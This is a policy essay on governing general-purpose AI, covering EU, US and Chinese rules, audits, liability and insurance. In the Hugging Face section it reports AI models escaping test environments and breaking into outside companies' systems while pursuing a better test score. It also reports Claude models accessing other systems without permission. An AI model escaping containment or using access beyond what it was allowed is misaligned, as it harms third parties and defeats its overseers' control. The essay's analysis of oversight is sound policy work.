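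A 2024 technical standard sets numerical pass marks for the assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. Most Western tests set no such error rate for general-purpose systems, but this one works because the state decides which answers are acceptable. The standard's list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values". A pass is therefore stronger evidence that a service complies with censorship than that it is safe.

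China has not given up rules for single applications. In December 2025 the regulator proposed separate rules for AI companions, which imitate human personalities.

### The American draft

American states have passed many kinds of AI laws, and in June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed dividing AI regulation between the states and the federal government. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the discussion draft, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment before introducing a bill. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy them.

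The federal rules that replaced the state ones would look much like SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for catastrophic risk, including risks from their internal use of a model, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks.

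There is a reasonable case for this division. A model is the same product in every state, and fifty sets of rules for training it would be costly to follow. States already regulate the doctors, landlords and employers who might use it. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls pre-emption a "generational mistake", because states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomes the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but says that state laws on child safety and consumer protection do far more. The draft would leave many of those laws in place if courts agree that they concern use.

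Courts might often find it hard to decide whether a law regulates development or use. Suppose a state copies the EU's ban and requires image tools to refuse to undress people. A developer can comply during development, by removing pornography from the training data or training the model to refuse, or during deployment, by putting a filter between the model and the user. The same law would then regulate development for one company and use for another, and a company that wanted to escape the law could choose its safeguards to do so.

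## Who checks that a general-purpose model is safe?

Rules on models and the companies that train them concern work done inside a few laboratories. A city inspector could open a wall and look at the wiring, but an outsider cannot tell from a chatbot's answers how its developer tested it. Someone therefore needs the right to examine the company's work and the skill to understand it. The EU has given that right to a public office. The United States has so far relied mostly on companies' promises, though a bill in Congress would use private verifiers.

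### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's duties on model developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, request access to a model and run its own evaluations, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

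The office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each model that Epoch AI counted above the systemic-risk threshold in June 2025, and developers have released more since. A panel of outside scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also advises the office.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects developers to have already drafted their documentation and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, and he found the office very cooperative before August.

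When the office requests information from a company, it still relies on the company's own account. It has also opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers. These channels may matter as much as the formal requests, because staff and business customers can contradict what a developer writes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, shortly before the new powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two models it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Stan called it the first documented case of its kind and reported that the models were trying to get a better result on their own test. Some people said the models had gone "rogue". According to an Associated Press story in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful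 models go public*, researchers objected that the word treats software like a person, since the system was working towards a goal that people had set.

Anthropic has reported four similar cases, in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

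The Italian news site Punto Informatico reports that in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. On the advice of the scientific panel, which Virkkunen had convened on 9 October, the AI Office asked both companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor what people do with their models.

The inquiry may depend on whether the AI Act applies at all. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first court disputes over the Act.

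If the lawyers are right, developers have no duties to the EU at a stage when models have already done damage. The official's reading is better for victims but still odd, because the duties would start only after the test environment had failed, and the AI Office could not require the developer beforehand to build a secure one. The dispute may matter less in OpenAI's case. Stan describes one of the two models as the company's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, the Act's security duties presumably covered it even if it was also being tested.

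### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but lacks formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licences or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

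On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. They agreed to four layers of checking:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
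2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and sees that the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes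 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

An auditor who starts in December may have no agreed minimum to audit against until the end of January, and each company will set its own minimum. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that have little in common. But its controls apply during training, the stage that EU lawyers are still arguing about. A company that kept its promises under the accord would have been checking its test environments well before any release.

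### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft they circulated in June because it covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. They introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their computing, revenue and spending on AI. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

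| Tier | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
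| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill counts money spent on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but it also requires a certain level of revenue. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier, so the bill would narrow the gap in California's law but not close it.

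A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and could raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, some models as capable as today's would fall below the thresholds, and the Under Secretary, unlike the European Commission, could not bring them back under the law.

The auditor and the verifier would do different jobs. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as a level of protection at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In the simplest case, with one possible catastrophe, a model passes as long as the chance of it is below:

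break-even probability = expected benefits ÷ cost of the catastrophe

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $160 billion and a catastrophe would cost as much as COVID-19 cost the United States, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion. The model would break even at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A verifier who put the risk at 0.5 per cent would pass it, and one who put the risk at 2 per cent would fail it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which verifier was right. A model with a 0.9 per cent risk would also pass, though many people would find that chance of another pandemic unacceptable. The minimum requirements that the Under Secretary has to write for these assessments would therefore matter a great deal.

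Verifiers could see unredacted records and question staff. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The Secretary could renew a 90-day suspension after making a new finding.

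A report that found problems short of an emergency would have less force. The developer would have to explain how it planned to respond to the verifier's recommendations and publish a redacted copy. The bill leaves later regulations to decide when the developer must make the fixes. In cities that had adopted the wiring code, electrical inspectors had a simpler sanction, because the power usually stayed off until the work passed.

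The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. The main remaining penalty would be losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

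The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the full House could vote in December, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

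The original July text barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Trahan's version probably has better prospects than the July one.

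### Who chooses the checker?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that they would know more than officials and adapt faster. Agencies understand advanced models less well than the laboratories do, and a test that Congress wrote into law this year might be useless by next year. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it licenses organisations to judge each developer's plan instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The non-profit Fathom, which has drafted model legislation for such schemes, wants verifiers to improve their methods by competing. Connecticut is already trying a version in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

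Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts most of this but argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that competition would work against safety, because developers in these schemes choose and pay the organisations that check them. A verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, with bad results.

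Choice can weaken the system even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each one has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that can sound out several before hiring one will find a favourable opinion with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

where n is the number of verifiers it approaches. With three verifiers the chance is 49 per cent, and with five it is 67 per cent. Verifiers that all used the same tests would make many of the same mistakes, so shopping around would help the developer less, but there would then be less point in having competitors.

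The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this. An auditor's pay may not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Underwriters Laboratories similarly charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent of the industry. A flat fee removes the reward for a particular verdict, but a developer could still replace a strict verifier when the contract ends.

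The bill's supporters would answer that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. Weil replies that catching lenient verifiers takes a public body with enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements, and that the scheme exists because governments supposedly lack that expertise. This objection is good but slightly overstated. An agency that rechecked one assessment in ten would need the same skills as the verifiers but far fewer people. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to test an earlier one, though Congress would have to fund the staff.

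Weil also thinks that supporters draw the wrong lesson from Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but toaster buyers want an honest label because they are usually the ones the toaster might burn. An AI model may harm people who never bought it, as happened when a test that another company was running damaged Hugging Face.

This difference is real, but it was smaller in the early years of electricity than Weil suggests. The wires over New York endangered passers-by who had not bought electric light, and city inspectors as well as customers gave manufacturers a reason to want a listing. Demand from officials can therefore make up for weak demand from customers. A verifier's report would have similar weight if the government barred very large developers from releasing a model without a favorable report, but the July bill does not require this.

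Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also pays if the assessment is wrong. A more modest change would be for the regulator to assign each developer a verifier, paid from a levy on the industry. Developers could then no longer choose their verifiers, and the regulator would not have to do the testing itself. But verifiers would compete to please the regulator, which might reward familiar methods over better ones.

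### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI use only public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope, as well as what the assessor publishes.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, covering its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Auditors would interview staff and inspect records of how the company uses its computing power. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The fourth would let them rule out serious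 deception by the company, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second, soon, for the most advanced.

The word "auditor" in the White House accord doesn't specify any of these levels, so a company could meet the accord's December deadline with an audit at the first level or something weaker. Anthropic has promised more than that, and plans to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5. Evaluators who work in the building might notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. But they might also come to see the company's staff as colleagues, and the company could presumably end the arrangement.

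The same proposal partly answers the objection about choice. It calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between the industry and its auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", like the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It treats new ways of paying auditors as urgent but does not settle on one. Weil and Ball are both among the paper's many contributors, who need not agree with all of it. Both see a need for outside checks, but they disagree about who should hire the auditors.

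Audits would also have to keep up with changes to the models. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks of an update, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the rest continuously. This is a more realistic way to handle weekly updates than certifying each model, but it would need far more auditors than now exist.

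### The case for government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, accepts that outside testers can help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument about clearances is the stronger one, because judging whether a model gives real help with a weapon requires knowledge that is partly secret. Limited capacity is also a problem for governments, as the small size of the EU's evaluation unit shows.

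His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most powerful models before release and after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an overworked agency would approve models by default.

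Government review of this kind would be narrow. The NSA would have no reason to check whether a model gives bad medical advice, and because it would see a model only just before release, its review could come too late to prevent an accident in testing like the one at Hugging Face. A verifier with continuous access to the company would be better placed to notice a weak test environment, while the NSA would be better placed to judge weapons risks. Congress could pass both bills, but it would have to reconcile them. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders as the only way any federal body could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

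## Who pays when a general-purpose model causes harm?

Outside checkers will miss some faults, and someone then has to bear the cost. In the earlier hospital example, doctors use a note-taking tool that a software firm built on a laboratory's general-purpose model. Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends weeks in intensive care, with the harm totalling $2 million.

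### One missing allergy

The laboratory knows the model best and can measure how often it omits details. But it has never seen this hospital's notes and may not know the hospital exists.

The software firm knows what the model has to do, so it can compare summaries with patient files before it sells the tool. It can also copy the allergy list straight from the record so that the model cannot omit it, which is probably the cheapest precaution anyone in the chain could take.

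The hospital holds the file that records the allergy and decides how much time doctors get to check. The doctor is the last person who could have prevented the injury, by reading the file or asking the patient.

The contracts leave most of the cost with the hospital. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms, usually with no promise about how well the model will perform, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The main developers protect customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

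Suppose the hospital paid the software firm $100,000 last year, and the firm has copied the laboratory's terms. If the patient wins $2 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $100,000 from the firm, so it bears at least 95 per cent of the loss. The firm can try to recover its $100,000 from the laboratory, but it would first have to show that the laboratory broke a promise.

Developers can reasonably want to limit their liability, since they cannot foresee every use of a model or price the risk. But a cap of one year's fees is unrelated to how much harm a fault can cause or who could have prevented it. Large customers might normally refuse such terms, but CSIS reports that they accept them because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

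A limit in a contract binds only the parties to it. The patient signed nothing, so they can sue the hospital, the firm or the laboratory if the law provides a claim. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and for $100 million of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS reported on the dispute.

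A deployer that deals directly with the public has little room to blame the machine. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars because the airline's website chatbot had misstated its refund rules. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an extreme case of the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum calls blaming the computer. The tribunal rejected this argument.

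It is less clear how far up the supply chain a claim can reach. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accuses Workday of discrimination over hiring software that it sells and employers use. CSIS presents this as a test case for deployers, but it is more relevant to downstream providers.

### Europe makes software a product

The EU's new product liability directive addresses part of the patient's problem. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after December 9", and a correction moved the start a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

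Like the 1985 directive it replaces, the new directive makes a manufacturer liable without fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The main change is that software now counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

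For the patient, the software firm is the tool's manufacturer, and the laboratory is probably liable too, as the maker of a component. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026), on the German draft, says that a component maker may be liable if it agreed to the integration and its component caused the damage. A laboratory that sells access to a model so that firms can build on it has presumably agreed. Neither company can use the liability limits in its contracts against the patient, or pay less because the doctor should have noticed the problem. Those limits still matter when the companies divide the compensation between them.

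The hospital stays outside the directive unless it substantially modifies the product. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could be such a modification. If so, a hospital that adapts the model to its own notes could be liable as a manufacturer while remaining far below the AI Act's one-third threshold for becoming a model provider.

Proof is the harder part for anyone suing over AI, because the company holds the evidence. Under the directive, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose its records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

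Germany has gone further by letting its courts also order disclosure from outsiders such as suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A laboratory might therefore have to hand over records in a suit against the software firm. The presumption does not apply to outsiders who refuse, and they may withhold trade secrets.

Under these rules, the court must still decide what makes a summary defective. The legal test is whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the software firm will say that its instructions told doctors to check every summary. A summary that omits an allergy is an easy case, but one that puts the important fact last would be much harder to judge.

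Updates are likely to create more liability for AI developers than for makers of simple products such as toasters. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The manufacturer can therefore be liable for a bad update, a missing safety update, or what a system learns after its sale. A substantial update may also bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Most models that change every few weeks are therefore likely to come under the new rules soon.

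The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. According to Computer Weekly, it does not cover bad career advice from a language model. It also does not compensate someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive on AI liability to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

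Makers may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will presumably use it for faults hidden among billions of parameters. Most of the states that have published laws or drafts keep the defence, but Finland's draft does not. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the period for judging whether the defect could have been discovered lasts as long as the maker controls the product, so the defence should weaken as research advances.

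At least four of the 27 member states have adopted national laws to implement the directive. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, and Germany published its act on 27 October. In August, the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament, and Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Matheson reports that Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December. The directive does not apply directly, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. A victim in a country that is late will therefore probably have to rely on the old law until parliament acts.

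CSIS doubts that the directive will change much this decade. The 1985 version produced few cases, and the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini, whom CSIS cites, thinks the reform keeps the limits that made it ineffective. The doubts seem right for small losses, which are rarely worth a lawsuit. But for an injury as serious as the patient's, the new rules on evidence remove one of the main obstacles to a claim.

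Britain has no equivalent yet. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027. Until the law changes, a British patient would generally have to prove negligence.

### American suits over users' deaths

The first big cases in the United States involve fewer companies, because the company that trains the model often runs the chatbot as well. That company also has records of the conversations, so it can hardly claim it was too far removed to know what happened.

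In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the characters. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided the case. The judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

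The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. In the summer of 2026, CSIS still listed the Raine case among the suits against OpenAI.

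Terms of use look like a weak defence in these cases. Under product law, a maker's liability usually depends on whether it could have foreseen the misuse, and a teenager ignoring the terms is easy to foresee. Section 230 also fits badly, because the company's own model, not a user, wrote the words. Causation is harder for the families to prove, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide.

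### Insurers step back

A hospital or software firm that loses such a case would normally turn to its insurer. Most business policies don't mention AI, and Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under this "silent" cover, which nobody has priced. Fire insurers responded to electric light by writing wiring rules, but insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by asking regulators to let them exclude it.

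CSIS reports that standard American insurance exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026, and that more than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions that year. State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to an April report in the technology publication The Information. An insurer may never use an exclusion after it is approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

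Some insurers have worded their AI exclusions very broadly. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose its cover for an ordinary medical mistake if the patient's lawyer wrongly blamed its AI software.

CSIS illustrates the retreat with a table based on work that predates the new exclusions. The broker Aon published that work in 2023, and the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research body, adapted it. The table compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and shows no cover for 90 of the 112 combinations. Many of those would be empty for any technology, since nobody expects employment insurance to pay for a patent dispute. The table does show that some policies offered cover for bodily injury, the cover that matters to the hospital.

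Specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI, but with low limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, one-fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through subsidiaries called captives, which would set money aside for losses but not transfer the risk to anyone else.

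Many businesses may not know whether their insurance covers generative AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses in early 2025, more than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered it. Some could be wrong and not find out until they make a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against claims over social media addiction, though the case did not concern AI exclusions.

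Businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300 per cent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, while gaps in insurance cover were opening. CSIS therefore overstates the effect of those gaps when it says that, for many and perhaps most firms, an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. The lack of cover may still hold some firms back, since Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which 60 per cent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over possible errors. The CSIS paper recommends independent verifiers as part of the remedy, and Fathom, which sponsored the research, promotes them.

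China's government has taken the opposite approach. In March 2026 four ministries and agencies named AI as a priority for specialised insurance, and the state-controlled insurer PICC already has a pilot policy for claims that AI-made content infringes someone's rights.

### The insurability test

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses happen at random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Two concern the market: whether premiums are adequate but affordable, and whether customers accept the limits on cover. The last two are whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and with the law.

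Generative AI fails three of the Geneva Association's nine criteria, according to the association's own summary: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the gap in information. CSIS reports these results inconsistently. It names loss frequency as a failure in one passage and average loss in another. It also says in one place that generative AI is under strain on five other criteria, and in another that it is at risk on all six others. Five fits the assessment better, because the association expects losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term, so loss frequency is presumably the one criterion that generative AI passes. The association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate.

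Insurers cannot reliably estimate the average loss because there is little history and the known losses differ enormously. CSIS lists Air Canada's $812 loss, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes all three to systems that confidently generate false content, but only Air Canada's loss fits that description. Criminals made the deepfake on purpose, and Anthropic settled over pirated books in its collection. An insurer that separated these risks would find each a little easier to price.

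The information gap is harder to close. An insurer cannot easily see which models a customer uses or whether staff check the results. Customers may become less careful once they are covered, and the riskiest customers have the most reason to buy cover. The Geneva Association found signs that riskier customers do seek more cover, since businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more.

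Purpose-built AI does much better on the same test, because it has one task and a measurable error rate. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 by agreeing an accuracy target with the customer and paying out when the system falls below it. An insurer could cover the hospital's triage program, which missed 15 per cent of urgent patients in testing, with a policy that pays out if the miss rate passes 20 per cent. It could not write the same kind of policy for free-form patient summaries, because they have no miss rate.

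### When every customer depends on one model

An insurer survives by selling to many customers whose losses are unrelated, which makes the average claim predictable. Suppose it has n customers, each with a yearly loss of variance s², which measures how widely the loss varies around its expected value. Let r be the correlation between any two customers' losses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together.

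The variance of the total is ns² for the customers taken singly, plus n(n − 1)rs² for the ways in which their losses move together. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average loss = s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]

As the insurer adds customers, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. If every customer depends on the same model, some risk remains however many customers the insurer adds.

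Suppose each customer has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, so the expected loss is $10,000. The table shows the typical swing in the average loss (its standard deviation) as a rounded percentage of that $10,000.

| Customers | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 140% | 330% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100% | 315% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% | 315% |

If customers' losses are unrelated, an insurer with a hundred times as many customers has a tenth of the year-to-year variation in claims per customer. If the losses have a correlation of 0.1, the variation barely changes. A fault in the shared model that makes every customer claim at once is enough to produce that correlation, even if it happens on average only one year in a thousand. In that year an insurer with 10,000 customers would owe $10 billion, a hundred times its expected annual claims.

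Spreading customers across models has limited benefit. If the insurer divided them evenly among three models whose faults were unrelated, the 315 per cent would fall to about 180 per cent. It could not fall much further because, according to Trout and colleagues, three developers account for over 80 per cent of deployments.

The example may be too pessimistic, since a fault that spoils medical summaries would not necessarily hurt a law firm that uses the same model. CSIS says that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, but it also cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed millions of computers at once. Insurers already have some experience of such shared failures in ordinary software, and AI seems to be a worse case of the same problem.

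An insurer can lower r most simply by excluding the shared cause. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding, for now, losses caused by failures at the model's developer. This makes sense for the insurer, but the hospital would lose cover for the fault it can do least about, and its contracts limit what it can recover from its suppliers.

### Should developers have to buy insurance?

Weil's proposal for compulsory liability insurance would put the cost of harm on developers and their insurers. The government would set the minimum cover developers had to buy and check that insurers could pay claims, but leave the technical judgements to the insurers. He compares this with car insurance, where insurers fund crash tests because they pay for the crashes.

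Compulsory insurance matters because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $10 billion of assets risks causing $50 billion of harm, it has no financial reason to prevent or insure against the last $40 billion. Compulsory cover up to $50 billion would make it pay a premium for that risk every year. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the developers who most underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest, and that a premium makes them take account of an insurer's estimate of the risk.

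Weil suggests that insurers could write yearly policies for a developer's whole company instead of one model, and reassess the risk after a major change such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights. They could charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for letting outsiders examine their models.

The immediate obstacle is that nobody sells enough insurance. Requiring $50 billion of cover would amount to a ban while OpenAI can reportedly find only $300 million. Weil says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. That is a good argument when the premium reflects the danger, but not when insurers refuse to offer cover because they cannot measure the danger. A minimum that started near the amount available and rose as insurers offered more would avoid a ban, though it would also do less at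 first.

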